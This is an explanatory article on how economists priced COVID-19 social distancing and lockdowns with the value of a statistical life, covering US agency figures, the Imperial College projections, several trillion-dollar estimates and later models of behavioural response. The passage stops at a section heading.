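# COVID-19 lockdown cost-benefit analyses as a precedent for pricing population-wide mortality risk

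## The value of a statistical life and the decision of March 2020

Cost-benefit analysis judges a public policy by comparing its benefits and costs in money. In 2020 and 2021, economists applied it to social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, which included both the contact people chose to avoid and the contact prevented by lockdown orders such as stay-at-home rules and business closures. They multiplied the number of deaths that distancing was projected to prevent by the value of a statistical life (VSL), a standard US figure of about $10 million per death, and compared the result with the economic output that would be lost. They estimated the benefits in the trillions of dollars. Critics disputed nearly every step. The dispute has continued since the pandemic because writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite these calculations as a precedent when they argue over how much a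 society should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone.

### How the VSL works

Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2020) explain in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?* that the method rests on two judgements about welfare: each person is the best judge of his or her own welfare, and a policy's effect on society is the sum of its effects on individuals. The analyst compares the policy with a baseline of what would have happened without it, and counts only the differences. The policy passes if people would pay more in total for the gains than it costs, though some people may still lose by it. The US Environmental Protection Agency notes in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page of questions and answers, that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, though this does not mean they will. It adds that policy-makers need separate information on who gains and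 who pays.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their own risk of death, stated per expected death prevented. Analysts use it to price the benefit of policies that make people safer. Suppose a regulation would lower the chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people, and each of them would pay $1,000 for that. Together they would pay $10 million, and the expected number of deaths would fall by one, so the VSL is $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by that person's risk reduction gives the same figure ($1,000 ÷ 0.0001).

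Nobody in the example has offered to pay $10 million. Lisa Robinson makes this point in The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life*, calling the $1,000 the fundamental measure and the conversion to $10 million a convenience. The EPA has proposed replacing the term "value of a statistical life" with "value of mortality risk reduction", because the current term suggests a price on a person's life. The agency also warns that the figure does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

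Most of the evidence on the value of a statistical life comes from labour markets. Economists compare wages in more and less dangerous jobs and infer how much money workers trade for small changes in their risk of death. Other studies look at what people spend on car safety options or smoke detectors, or ask them in surveys what they would pay to lower their risk. The wage studies leave out children, most retired people and anyone else outside the labour force, and the risks involved are small. The EPA says its regulations typically lower risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year for large numbers of people, and it wants estimates of what people would pay for changes of about that size.

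Three related terms come up often in the COVID-19 debate. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk, and it cannot exceed what the person has. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for a stated increase in risk. It has no such limit, because a person might refuse any sum to accept certain death. The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) is the money value of one expected year of life. Analysts usually calculate it by dividing a VSL by remaining life expectancy, with later years discounted.

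### What US agencies use now

The COVID-19 analyses mostly used a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million because the central values of the EPA, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Transportation were all about that at 2019 prices and incomes. The official figures are now higher. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central VSL of $14.1 million for risk changes in 2026, with low and high values of $6.6 million and $21.5 million, in 2025 dollars. The current table in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $10.9 million for 2019. The EPA still uses $7.4 million in 2006 dollars and tells its analysts to update it to the year of the analysis.

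Very little of this increase reflects new evidence about how people value risk. HHS still starts from a literature review's midpoint of $9.0 million in 2013 dollars, then adjusts it for inflation and real income growth, assuming that the VSL rises in proportion to income (an income elasticity of 1.0). So $10 million is still a fair figure in 2020 dollars, and anyone who redoes one of the pandemic analyses with $14 million must also restate the costs in today's dollars.

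HHS derives its VSLY from the same $14.1 million. A 40-year-old, the average age in the underlying studies, can expect to live another 40.7 years. Discounting at 3 percent a year reduces these to 23.1 years, and $14.1 million divided by 23.1 is about $611,000. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the VSLY is $1,030,000. The change in discount rate alone raises the VSLY by a factor of about 1.7.

Guidance on using these numbers has changed more than the numbers themselves. In February 2025 the Office of Management and Budget rescinded the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, its guidance to all federal agencies on regulatory analysis, and reinstated the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). A year later the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it was withdrawing guidance that set the VSL for under-18s at twice the adult value. It said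 the evidence for doubling was too thin and returned to a single value for all ages.

The largest change came in January 2026, when the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, on the ground that its estimates were too uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that expert panels had repeatedly endorsed the agency's way of handling uncertainty, and that the EPA applies its new standard only to benefits. That complaint seems fair, since the EPA's analysis spends six lines on uncertainty in the costs but still counts them. For decades, deaths avoided by reducing these two pollutants had supplied most of the measured benefits of federal regulation, so the decision ended what had been the main use of the VSL.

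### What the epidemic models projected

A VSL is no use without a number of deaths to multiply it by, and in March 2020 that number had to come from a model. The standard simple one is the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people and moves them from one state to the next as time passes. Two rates drive it: how quickly infectious people pass the virus to susceptible ones, and how quickly infectious people recover. (Versions that count deaths add a third, for those who die.)

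*The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve* (Thunström, Newbold and colleagues, 2020), one of the early COVID-19 cost-benefit analyses, assumes that people stay infectious for 6.5 days on average and that each case at the start of the outbreak infects 2.4 others. Epidemiologists call the number of people each early case infects the basic reproduction number, or R0. Cases multiply at first because almost everyone is susceptible. Later, more of the people an infectious person meets have already had the virus. Once the susceptible share of the population falls below 1/2.4, or about 42 percent, each case produces fewer than one new case on average and the epidemic starts to shrink. Many more people still catch the virus after that point, because so many are infectious at the peak. In the paper's simulation without social distancing, 287 million Americans caught the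 virus, nearly nine in ten.

An SIR model represents social distancing as a reduction in the contact rate. In the basic version, only the modeller can change that rate, so people in the model do not reduce their contacts on their own as deaths rise.

The projection that most shaped the argument came from a more elaborate model. On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, with results for Great Britain and the United States. They simulated individuals rather than three pools of people, used census data to place them in households, schools and workplaces, and let the virus spread through contacts in each place and in the wider community. Their central case also used an R0 of 2.4. They projected that, without control measures or changes in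 behaviour, 81 percent of both populations would catch the virus, daily deaths would peak after about three months, and 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

If 81 percent of the 328 million people in the United States were infected, there would be 266 million infections, and 2.2 million deaths would be a little over 0.8 percent of those. The team had estimated that the virus would kill 0.9 percent of the people it infected in Great Britain, where the population is older.

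Ferguson and colleagues described the scenario with 2.2 million deaths as unlikely, and thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour a good deal without any government telling them to. People did, so 2.2 million is a poor baseline for judging what lockdown orders achieved. The figure also excludes extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, which would raise the total. In the same simulation, demand for critical-care beds peaked at more than 30 times the supply.

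The team then looked at mitigation policies, which slow an epidemic without stopping it. The best version they found combined home isolation of cases, quarantine for their households and social distancing for the over-70s. It would halve deaths, but 1.1 to 1.2 million people in the United States would still die even if every patient could get treatment. Critical-care demand would be at least eight times what hospitals could meet.

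Suppression aims to make each case infect fewer than one other person on average, so that case numbers fall. For Great Britain, the team simulated adding two measures to the household ones: distancing of the whole population, and closure of schools and universities. Both switched on and off according to the number of patients in intensive care. Deaths over two years fell from 510,000 to between 8,700 and 39,000, depending on how early the restrictions began, but distancing had to be in force 71 to 78 percent of the time. Restrictions of this kind would have to continue until a vaccine arrived, perhaps for 18 months or more. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, but stated that they had not considered the economic or ethical implications.

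### The question and its four inputs

That left the economic question open. Without a vaccine or a proven treatment, governments could protect people only by keeping them apart, and by late March they were doing so on a scale with no modern precedent. Was it worth what it cost? In the notation of a cost-benefit analysis,

net benefit = (D₀ − D₁) × V − C

where D₀ is the number of deaths in the baseline, D₁ the number with social distancing, V the value per death prevented and C the cost, also measured against the baseline. Three of the inputs are visible in the formula: deaths prevented, value per death and cost. The fourth is the treatment of large risks, that is, whether V can stay the same when each person's risk falls by a lot rather than a little.

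The number of deaths a lockdown would prevent, the value of a statistical life (V) and the cost of the lockdown (C) were all uncertain. A policy that held US deaths to 200,000 would prevent 2 million deaths compared with Ferguson and colleagues' unmitigated scenario, but only about half as many compared with their mitigated one. The usual V was based on people of working age, while the virus mostly killed the old. On 20 March, Goldman Sachs forecast that US output would shrink by 3.8 percent in 2020, and eleven days later it forecast 6.2 percent. Even a correct forecast would not have given C directly, because an uncontrolled epidemic would also have damaged the economy.

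Robinson recommends reporting a break-even value, the value of an input at which benefits equal costs, as one way to deal with so much uncertainty. If distancing cost $5 trillion and prevented a million deaths, its benefits would exceed its costs at any VSL above $5 million. If it prevented only 250,000 deaths, the break-even VSL would be $20 million, and its costs would exceed its benefits at the usual VSL of $10 million.

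The episode went beyond ordinary regulatory analysis because it required analysts to value large risks. Spread over the whole population, 2.2 million deaths is an average risk of about 1 in 150 per person, some 67 times the 1 in 10,000 risk in the textbook example. The risk also varied greatly by age. If 81 percent of every age group had caught the virus, Ferguson and colleagues' fatality estimates would imply a risk of death of roughly 1 in 4,000 for people in their twenties and 1 in 13 for people over 80.

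Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, attributes the difficulty to the size of the risk reduction. The VSL is a marginal rate, the price of a small reduction in risk, but controlling the pandemic offered a non-marginal one. At $10 million per expected death, a person pays $1,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and $10,000 to remove one of 1 in 1,000. Removing a risk of 1 in 100 at the same rate would take $100,000, well above the median US household's annual income of about $60,000. In a pandemic, the whole country also needs the protection at the same time. By Hammitt's calculation, preventing even 100,000 deaths, less than a twentieth of the Imperial College projection, would justify giving up $1 trillion, or nearly 5 percent of US output.

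## Multiplying projected deaths by the VSL: how the trillion-dollar estimates were made

Several economists multiplied projected deaths by a figure close to the ordinary VSL, most of them in March and early April 2020. Their calculations are simple enough to redo with a calculator, which shows which inputs affect the result most.

### Pricing the deaths alone

The largest estimate was also one of the earliest. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, published it on 13 March 2020, three days before the Imperial College projections, in ProMarket's *Captured Western Governments Are Failing the Coronavirus Test*. He started from official forecasts that the virus would infect about 200 million Americans and that 5 percent of them would become critically ill. If hospitals had room, one in five of those patients would die. Zingales put the fatality rate in that case at 0.9 percent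 of everyone infected, the rate in China outside Hubei province. If hospitals were full, nine in ten would die, which gives a fatality rate of 4.5 percent, the rate in Hubei. With 200 million infections, 1.8 million people would die if hospitals had room and 9 million if they were full. Just slowing the virus enough for hospitals to cope could therefore save 7.2 million lives.

Zingales took a VSL of $14.5 million and cut it by 37 percent, to about $9.1 million, because most of the victims would be old. Multiplying that by 7.2 million deaths gives $65 trillion, or three times the yearly output (GDP) of the United States. He concluded that the country should be willing to stop production for up to three years. He also made a more cautious estimate, using a third as many infections and half the Hubei fatality rate. In that case, 67 million infections at an extra fatality rate of 1.35 percent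 (2.25 minus 0.9) produce 900,000 extra deaths, worth $8.2 trillion or 4.6 months of output.

Casey Mulligan, Zingales's colleague at Chicago and a former chief economist of President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, thought the $65 trillion estimate was too high by a factor of a hundred or more. In a recording for Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't* podcast, he objected that Zingales had exaggerated the number of deaths, the share a shutdown would prevent and the value per death, and had ignored other ways of protecting people. Zingales replied that the argument for a shutdown would still hold if the estimate were off by any smaller factor. Even at $4 million per death and 2 million extra deaths, the loss would be $8 trillion.

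That reply works for a short shutdown but not for one lasting three years. Russ Roberts of the Hoover Institution pointed out on the same podcast that an economy shut down for three years would lose much more than three years of GDP. According to a reply in Econlib's *The VSL Quandary*, the measures would probably kill over 30 million people to save 7.2 million. Zingales mostly agreed with Roberts and accepted his description of the calculation as a reductio ad absurdum aimed at people who thought the deaths too few to justify any shutdown.

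Less than two weeks after Zingales's article, two other Chicago economists, Greenstone and Nigam (2020), used a better source for projected deaths, the Imperial College simulation. In *Does Social Distancing Matter?*, they valued three to four months of "moderate" distancing from late March. The measures included seven days' isolation for people with symptoms and 14 days' voluntary quarantine for their households, and were essentially those that Ferguson and colleagues had found would halve deaths.

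Greenstone and Nigam projected that distancing would save 1.7 million lives by 1 October. About 1.1 million people, roughly half of the 2.2 million who would die in the uncontrolled scenario, would live because fewer people would be infected. The other 630,000 would live because intensive care units would not overflow. Greenstone and Nigam had to add the deaths from overflow because the 2.2 million figure excluded them. Distancing also delays some deaths. According to a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, daily deaths are higher with distancing than without it for part of the period, because fewer people have become immune.

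They then gave each age group its own VSL, based on a 2006 model by Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel. The model derives the value of a person's remaining life from the consumption and leisure they can expect, allowing for health. The VSL peaked at $16.1 million at around age 30 and fell to $3.7 million for people in their seventies and $1.5 million for those over 80, according to David Lever's summary for ProMarket. People over 70 made up two-thirds of the prevented deaths but accounted for less than 40 percent of the dollar benefit.

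Adding up the age groups gives $7.9 trillion, or about $60,000 per US household. Spread over the 1.76 million deaths in the unrounded projection, that is an average of $4.5 million per death. The Bloomberg column *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful* (26 March 2020) valued the same 1.7 million deaths "under standard assumptions" at $17 trillion, which matches a flat $10 million per death. Using values that vary by age therefore roughly halved the total. USC Schaeffer Center's *The Economic Rationale for Strong Action Now Against COVID-19* reached $8.5 trillion with a simpler calculation. It multiplied the worst case reported from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also 1.7 million deaths, by a value of about $5 million for a typical victim aged 60.

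Greenstone and Nigam left out the costs of distancing. Greenstone told the Becker Friedman Institute's podcast that this was intentional, and described the paper as "kind of an accounting exercise" on the benefit side. He thought $7.9 trillion was probably too low because it omitted non-fatal illness and the relief of knowing that the epidemic was under control, and because people might pay proportionately more to remove a large risk than a small one. The last reason is doubtful, since people cannot pay more than they have, and later work by Hall, Jones and Klenow suggests the opposite.

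He also said that the benefits were so large that fine-tuned trade-offs could wait. However large the benefits, that conclusion also requires an estimate of the costs. The first serious cost estimate was $7.2 trillion, nearly as much as Greenstone and Nigam's benefit estimate, although it covered a different package of measures.

### Subtracting the lost output

That cost estimate comes from Thunström and colleagues, who finished their analysis in early April. They set out to calculate

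net benefit = V × (D₀ − D₁) − Σ (Y₀ₜ − Y₁ₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

which is the earlier formula with the cost C written out. Y₀ₜ and Y₁ₜ are GDP in year t without and with distancing, and r is the discount rate. The sum runs over a planning horizon, which they set at 30 years.

The deaths come from an SIR model that starts with 4,165 infections, the CDC's count for 17 March. Each early case infects 2.4 others. Distancing cuts contacts by 38 percent, a figure the team took from research on Australia's response to the 1918 influenza, so each early case then infects 2.4 × 0.62 = 1.49 others. A reader can check the infection totals without running the simulation, because in a basic SIR model the share of the population that ever catches the virus, z, satisfies

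z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where R is the number of people each early case infects. With R at 2.4, z is 0.88. With R at 1.49, it is 0.57. In a population of 328 million, those shares are about 287 million and 188 million people, which match the paper's totals.

Deaths depend on how many people are ill at once. The team assumed that the health system could treat 36 million infected people at a time, half the number at the peak of the uncontrolled epidemic. The fatality rate is 0.5 percent for cases below that threshold and 1.5 percent for cases above it. With distancing, the peak stays under the threshold, so deaths are 0.5 percent of 188 million infections, or 941,000. Without distancing, 0.5 percent of 287 million is 1.44 million, and the higher fatality rate above the threshold adds roughly 740,000, for a total of 2.18 million. Distancing therefore saves 1.24 million lives, worth $12.4 trillion at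 $10 million each.

About 60 percent of those lives depend on the overflow assumption. If hospitals could treat everyone, distancing would save only about half a million people, worth $5 trillion, which is less than the $7.2 trillion cost. The paper calls the 36 million threshold a critical assumption, but little supported it. The threshold probably overstated hospital capacity, since Ferguson and colleagues had projected demand for critical care at 30 times supply. A lower threshold would still leave the net benefit positive.

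To estimate the cost, the team needed three paths for GDP. Without the virus, GDP would have grown by 1.75 percent a year. For the path with distancing, they used the Goldman Sachs forecast of 31 March: a fall of 6.2 percent in 2020, then growth of 5.5, 3.5 and 2.0 percent, and 1.75 percent a year after that. Nobody had forecast the path without distancing beyond the first year. For that year, the team chose a fall of 2.0 percent, near the low end of published estimates, which ranged from 1.5 to 8.4 percent. This made the first-year shortfall from the no-virus path 47 percent as large as the shortfall with distancing, or (2.0 + 1.75) / (6.2 + 1.75). The team assumed that this ratio would stay the same in every later year.

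Over 30 years, at a 3 percent discount rate, the virus costs $13.7 trillion in output with distancing and $6.49 trillion without it. The difference, $7.21 trillion, is the cost of distancing. Subtracting it from the $12.4 trillion leaves a net benefit of about $5.2 trillion.

The team also calculated the break-even value of each input, holding the others fixed.

| Input | Value used | Net benefit turns negative |
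|---|---|---|
| VSL | $10 million | below $5.85 million |
| Fall in 2020 GDP with distancing | 6.2% | at 8.5% or more |
| Cut in contacts | 38% | below 19.6% |
| Fatality rate above the hospital threshold | 1.5% | below 0.81% |
| Hospital threshold | 36 million infected | above 54.6 million |
| People infected by each early case | 2.4 | below 1.33 or above 4.46 |

The last row has two limits because distancing has little benefit against a virus that barely spreads, and a 38 percent cut in contacts hardly slows one that spreads very easily. The upper limit mattered at the time because the CDC had just published an article estimating, from Chinese case reports, that each early case might infect 5.7 others. Distancing would have to cut contacts by about half to be worth its cost against a virus that contagious.

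The VSL in the first row is the most open to challenge. At the $4.5 million average from Greenstone and Nigam's age-specific values, the same distancing would produce a net loss of about $1.6 trillion. Later recalculations with age-adjusted values also changed the findings substantially.

The assumption about economic recovery matters nearly as much. The net benefit drops to $2.1 trillion if the economy recovers faster without distancing than in the team's main case, and rises to $7.8 trillion if it recovers more slowly.

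Over a long enough horizon, the result turns negative. All the benefits arrive in the first year, but under Goldman's growth rates output never returns to its old path. After 2023, GDP with distancing stays about 2.5 percent below where it would have been without the virus, and a little over half of that gap counts each year as a cost of distancing. If the gap continues beyond year 30, the accumulated cost exceeds the $12.4 trillion benefit at a horizon of roughly 65 to 70 years. A higher discount rate improves the case for distancing, whereas it usually weakens the case for climate policy, where the costs come first. It's hard to believe that restrictions in 2020 would still be lowering output in 2085, and the authors regard the permanent gap as a conservative assumption.

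A more serious problem seems to be that the benefits and costs are based on different lengths of distancing. The deaths come from a model in which distancing lasts as long as the outbreak. With each early case infecting 1.49 others, infections at first double about every nine days, so the epidemic would peak in late July and take months more to die down. But the authors acknowledge that Goldman's forecast assumed economic activity would pick up in the summer. The true cost of the policy they modelled was therefore probably higher than $7.2 trillion.

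In *If 1 life costs $10M, economists say keep the U.S. closed* (Chemnick, 2020), Mulligan made the related complaint that the team had used something like a worst case for infections and deaths but not an equally bad one for the economy, especially for people who could not work from home. However, the team also used a low initial GDP loss in the uncontrolled scenario, and a larger loss would have strengthened the case for distancing. Counting non-fatal illness would have strengthened it too. That December, Thunström and Newbold (2020) listed non-fatal illness among their omissions in *Is physical distancing worth it, given its tremendous costs to the economy?*, along with the effects of isolation on mental health and of closed schools on children.

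Like the Imperial College scenario with 2.2 million deaths, the team's baseline assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. The $5.2 trillion therefore covers voluntary distancing as well as distancing under lockdown orders.

### Pricing the pandemic instead of a policy

The best-known figure appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2020. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, Harvard economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion if the country largely contained it by the autumn of 2021. They added four losses together to reach this total, and the paper's appendix shows the calculations.

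Premature deaths account for $4.4 trillion. The virus had killed about 190,000 people by late September and was killing 5,000 a week, so another year at that rate would bring the total to 450,000. Studies had also found many extra deaths from other causes, so the paper adds 40 percent, for a rounded total of 625,000. It values each death at $7 million, a deliberately conservative figure compared with the $10 million it cites as usual in environmental and health policy.

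Lasting illness adds $2.6 trillion, based on a projected 3.2 million survivors of severe or critical COVID-19, a third of whom would have long-term complications and each lose 35 percent of the value of a life. Anxiety and depression add $1.6 trillion, based on 79 million more adults with symptoms, each losing a fifth of a year of good health, with a full year valued at $100,000. The remaining $7.6 trillion is lost output, the gap between the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts from before and after the pandemic began, summed from 2020 to 2030.

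Some of these figures are inconsistent with each other. The mental health item values a year of life at $100,000, but dividing $7 million per life by the 23 discounted years that HHS uses for a 40-year-old gives about $300,000. Using that value would triple the item. The lost output is in 2012 dollars, and converting it to 2020 dollars would add roughly $1 trillion. Both corrections raise the total, so the estimate is conservative on these points.

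However, $16 trillion is the cost of the whole pandemic, and no policy could have recovered all of it. To value a policy, an analyst needs to know how much of that cost it would remove. Cutler and Summers counted the deaths they expected with the precautions Americans were then taking. Their $7.6 trillion in lost output combines the damage from the virus with the damage from distancing. An analyst could count much of that sum as a cost of lockdown orders or as a reason to keep them, depending on whether they blamed the recession on the orders or on fear of infection.

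Cutler and Summers did that calculation for one policy, a national programme of testing and contact tracing. They assumed that testing 100,000 people would cost $6 million and find about 5,000 infections. Isolating those people and tracing their contacts would reduce onward transmission by 45 percent and prevent about 2,750 cases, including 14 deaths worth $96 million and 33 severe or critical cases worth $80 million, for a return of about 30 times the cost. The 2,750 seems to be a slip, because 45 percent of 5,000 is 2,250. With that number the return is about 24 times the cost, which hardly weakens the argument. At 30 million tests a week, the programme would cost around $100 billion a year. This is a much better use of the VSL than the headline figure, because it compares a specific expense with the deaths and illness it would prevent.

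By April 2022 there was enough evidence to redo the estimate. Institute for Progress' *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) also arrived at about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion, but the match with Cutler and Summers' total is largely luck. It put lost output at $1.3 trillion to $2.4 trillion, down from $7.6 trillion, partly because of government stimulus. It put the harm to mental health at $2.3 trillion to $6.3 trillion, up from $1.6 trillion. It also added costs that Cutler and Summers had left out, including lost schooling and the economic drag from the taxes needed to pay for relief.

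In its recount, the Institute projected 1.1 to 1.4 million excess deaths, about twice as many as Cutler and Summers, but valued them at $3.3 trillion to $6.5 trillion, a range that includes the original $4.4 trillion. A lower value per death offset the higher count. The Institute had switched from a value per life to a value of about $500,000 per year of healthy life, and since most of the dead were old, that works out at only $3 million to $4.6 million per death.

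### Where an eightfold difference comes from

The table puts the estimates side by side. Values per death marked as averages are the total divided by the number of deaths.

| Estimate | Deaths | Value per death | Value of the deaths | Did it count costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zingales, March 2020 | 7.2 million prevented | $9.1 million | $65 trillion | No |
| Zingales, cautious version | 0.9 million prevented | $9.1 million | $8.2 trillion | No |
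| Greenstone and Nigam, March 2020 | 1.7 million prevented | $4.5 million (average) | $7.9 trillion | No |
| Bloomberg, March 2020 | 1.7 million prevented | $10 million | $17 trillion | No |
| Thunström and colleagues, April 2020 | 1.24 million prevented | $10 million | $12.4 trillion | Yes: $7.2 trillion of lost output, leaving $5.2 trillion |
| Cutler and Summers, October 2020 | 625,000 expected | $7 million | $4.4 trillion of a $16 trillion loss | No policy valued; lost output is part of the loss |
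| Institute for Progress, April 2022 | 1.1 to 1.4 million expected | $3 million to $4.6 million (average) | $3.3 trillion to $6.5 trillion of a $10 trillion to $22 trillion loss | No policy valued; lost output is part of the loss |

Zingales's estimate of $65 trillion is about eight times Greenstone and Nigam's $7.9 trillion because he used four times as many projected deaths and valued each one twice as highly.

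The death estimates differ because of their assumptions about what happens when hospitals fill up, not because of the number of infections. Zingales assumed 200 million infections, fewer than the 266 million implied by the Imperial College projections or the 287 million in Thunström and colleagues' model. But hospital overflow accounts for 7.2 million deaths in Zingales's calculation, compared with about 740,000 in Thunström and colleagues' and 630,000 in Greenstone and Nigam's. Zingales raised the fatality rate by 3.6 percentage points for all 200 million infections, as if hospitals were full throughout the epidemic. Thunström and colleagues raised it by one point, and only for infections above the threshold for hospital overflow, about a quarter of the total. The 4.5 percent fatality rate from Hubei was also almost certainly too high to apply to all infections, because it was based on confirmed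 cases and many mild cases there went undetected.

The gap in value per death comes from how the estimates adjust for age. Zingales lowered the value by 37 percent for old age, while Greenstone and Nigam lowered it by more than 90 percent between age 30 and the eighties. Thunström and colleagues counted fewer deaths than Greenstone and Nigam but found a larger benefit because they valued every death at $10 million, regardless of age.

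Much of the disagreement in the table arises because economists could not settle in March 2020 how many patients would die for lack of a hospital bed, or how much less, if at all, an old person's safety is worth. Only one of the policy estimates includes the costs, which caused most of the public argument.

### What newspapers and officials did with the figures

People were already debating the shutdown when the estimates came out. By 24 March, according to the New York Times' *Shutdown Spotlights Economic Cost of Saving Lives* (2020), President Trump and prominent business figures were questioning whether a long shutdown was wise. Greenstone had hoped to add a dollar value for the benefits of distancing to that debate. He said on the podcast that the costs appeared on television every few minutes in dollars, and that "the dollars often win" against something that isn't measured in dollars.

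Headlines soon repeated his own figure without its qualifications. The Wall Street Journal's *Value of Social Distancing* (2020) carried $7.9 trillion in its headline on 25 March. Five days later, in *Social distancing creates $8 trillion in economic benefits, study says*, Morris (2020) wrote in *Fortune* that distancing could save the country $8 trillion. Further down, Morris quoted Greenstone and Nigam's warning that they had estimated only gross benefits because they knew of no comprehensive estimate of the costs. He also reported their more cautious estimate that the benefit would still be $3.6 trillion if daily deaths peaked 60 percent below the Imperial College projection.

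Chemnick made a different error in mid-April, when she reported on Thunström and colleagues for E&E News and wrote that distancing could save the US economy $5.2 trillion. In the paper, distancing shrinks the economy by $7.2 trillion over 30 years. The $5.2 trillion is a gain in welfare, the amount by which the value people place on their own safety exceeds the output they lose. That gain would not appear in GDP and could not be taxed or spent.

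The $16 trillion estimate led to the same confusion. The Los Angeles Times headline *COVID-19 will cost U.S. $16 trillion, almost a full year's GDP* (2020) suggests that the country would lose nearly a year's output, but more than half of the total was the monetary value of death and illness. The article itself explained this, as did CBS News, which listed the components separately.

There is little evidence that the calculations changed any decision. When Trump was asked what measures he would use to decide on reopening, he pointed to his head and said, "That's my metric." Former White House economists who spoke to Chemnick disagreed about whether the administration was doing any such analysis. Jason Shogren, a co-author of the Thunström paper who had served under President Clinton, thought that staff economists must be doing it, though their work might never reach the top. Mulligan doubted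 it, and said that officials learned about the costs of a shutdown mainly from people complaining to Congress and the White House.

Cutler and Summers had a more modest use in mind for their $16 trillion total, which Cutler said helped to "frame the scale of the intervention that's appropriate" (Harvard Gazette, *What might COVID cost the U.S.?*, 2020). In *JAMA*, they asked Congress to devote at least 5 percent of any COVID-19 relief package to testing and tracing. The Institute for Progress reported in 2022 that policy discussions had cited the total extensively, and it used its own recount to value pandemic prevention. Assuming that a future pandemic would do at least $5 trillion of harm, it calculated that any investment that lowered the chance of one by a single percentage point would be worth at least $50 billion.

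## Estimating how many deaths the orders prevented

People who fear a virus avoid crowds even without being told to, so Americans would still have distanced a great deal without lockdown orders. Thunström and colleagues' estimate of a $5.2 trillion net benefit uses a baseline with no distancing, so it doesn't measure the effect of the orders alone.

The baseline in the cost-benefit formula can therefore be either of two death tolls. Let Dₙ be the number of deaths if nobody reacts to the virus, Dᵥ the number if people react only as they choose, and D₁ the number if they also face orders. Then

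Dₙ − D₁ = (Dₙ − Dᵥ) + (Dᵥ − D₁)

Voluntary caution reduces deaths from Dₙ to Dᵥ, and the orders reduce them further, to D₁. The total reduction, Dₙ − D₁, can be used to assess whether social distancing was worthwhile, but assessing whether governments should have issued orders requires the reduction from the orders alone, Dᵥ − D₁. The early estimates gave the total, which people then used to argue about the orders.

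The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that these analyses attributed all the lives saved and all the lost output to policy. Restaurants and airlines lost customers well before the lockdowns, and sports leagues cancelled their schedules before anyone banned large events. Nobody could observe Dᵥ in a country where most states issued orders within a few weeks of each other, so researchers have had to estimate it, either with a model of how people react or by comparing places with different rules.

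### Adding behaviour to the SIR model

Atkeson (2021), in *Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics*, showed how much one extra term changes the forecast. He let the transmission rate, β, which a standard SIR model holds fixed, fall as deaths rise:

β(t) = β̄ × e^(−κd(t) + ψ(t))

Here β̄ is the winter transmission rate before anyone reacts, d(t) is the share of the population dying each day, ψ(t) adjusts for the season, and κ measures how strongly behaviour responds to deaths.

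His initial value for κ is 250,000. A day with 1,000 deaths among 330 million Americans then makes the behavioural part of the exponent −0.76, and transmission falls to 47 percent of its normal level. In winter each early case would infect three others if nobody reacted, so transmission has to fall to a third of normal before infections stop growing. That happens at about 1,450 deaths a day. When deaths rise above that number, people withdraw further and the epidemic shrinks. When deaths fall below it, people go out more and the epidemic grows again. Atkeson also assumed that people tired of precautions late in 2020, which cut κ to 37.5 percent of its initial value and raised the balancing point to about 3,900 deaths a day. (Both numbers fall as more people become immune.)

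Actual daily deaths in the first year stayed in four digits, as this arithmetic implies. Without the behavioural term, the same model predicts a peak of more than 30,000 deaths a day and an end to the epidemic by the autumn of 2020.

In this run of Atkeson's model, adding the behavioural term reduces the long-run death toll much less, from 1.5 million to 1.27 million, because people become less cautious as deaths fall and the virus then returns until enough people are immune.

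| Assumptions | Deaths in the long run |
|---|---|
| No behavioural response, no vaccine | 1.5 million |
| Behavioural response, no vaccine | 1.27 million |
| Behavioural response and two years of extra measures, no vaccine | 1.27 million |
| Behavioural response, vaccination from January 2021 | 672,000 |
| Behavioural response, extra measures and vaccination | 292,000 |

The extra measures include masks, distancing rules, and testing with contact tracing. Atkeson assumed that from May 2020 they would halve transmission on top of what people and governments were already doing. Without a vaccine, they prevent almost no deaths in the long run, because people relax as deaths fall and the virus spreads again once the measures end. With a vaccine, they prevent 380,000 deaths, worth $3.8 trillion at $10 million each. So the benefit of restrictions in the spring of 2020 depended largely on whether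 a vaccine would arrive within a year or so, which nobody then knew. If the chance of that was 50%, the expected benefit in this model would have been about $1.9 trillion.

Atkeson explains in the online appendix that the behavioural term, κ, is the sum of private caution and public rules that tighten when deaths rise, and that he did not try to separate them. The 1.27 million therefore can't be read as the toll without orders. He chose some of the other key values by trial and error, and the model fitted some places outside the United States and the United Kingdom poorly. His result is good evidence that a reaction to deaths flattened the curve, but it doesn't show how much of that reaction came from individuals and how much from governments.

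### How far people protect themselves and others

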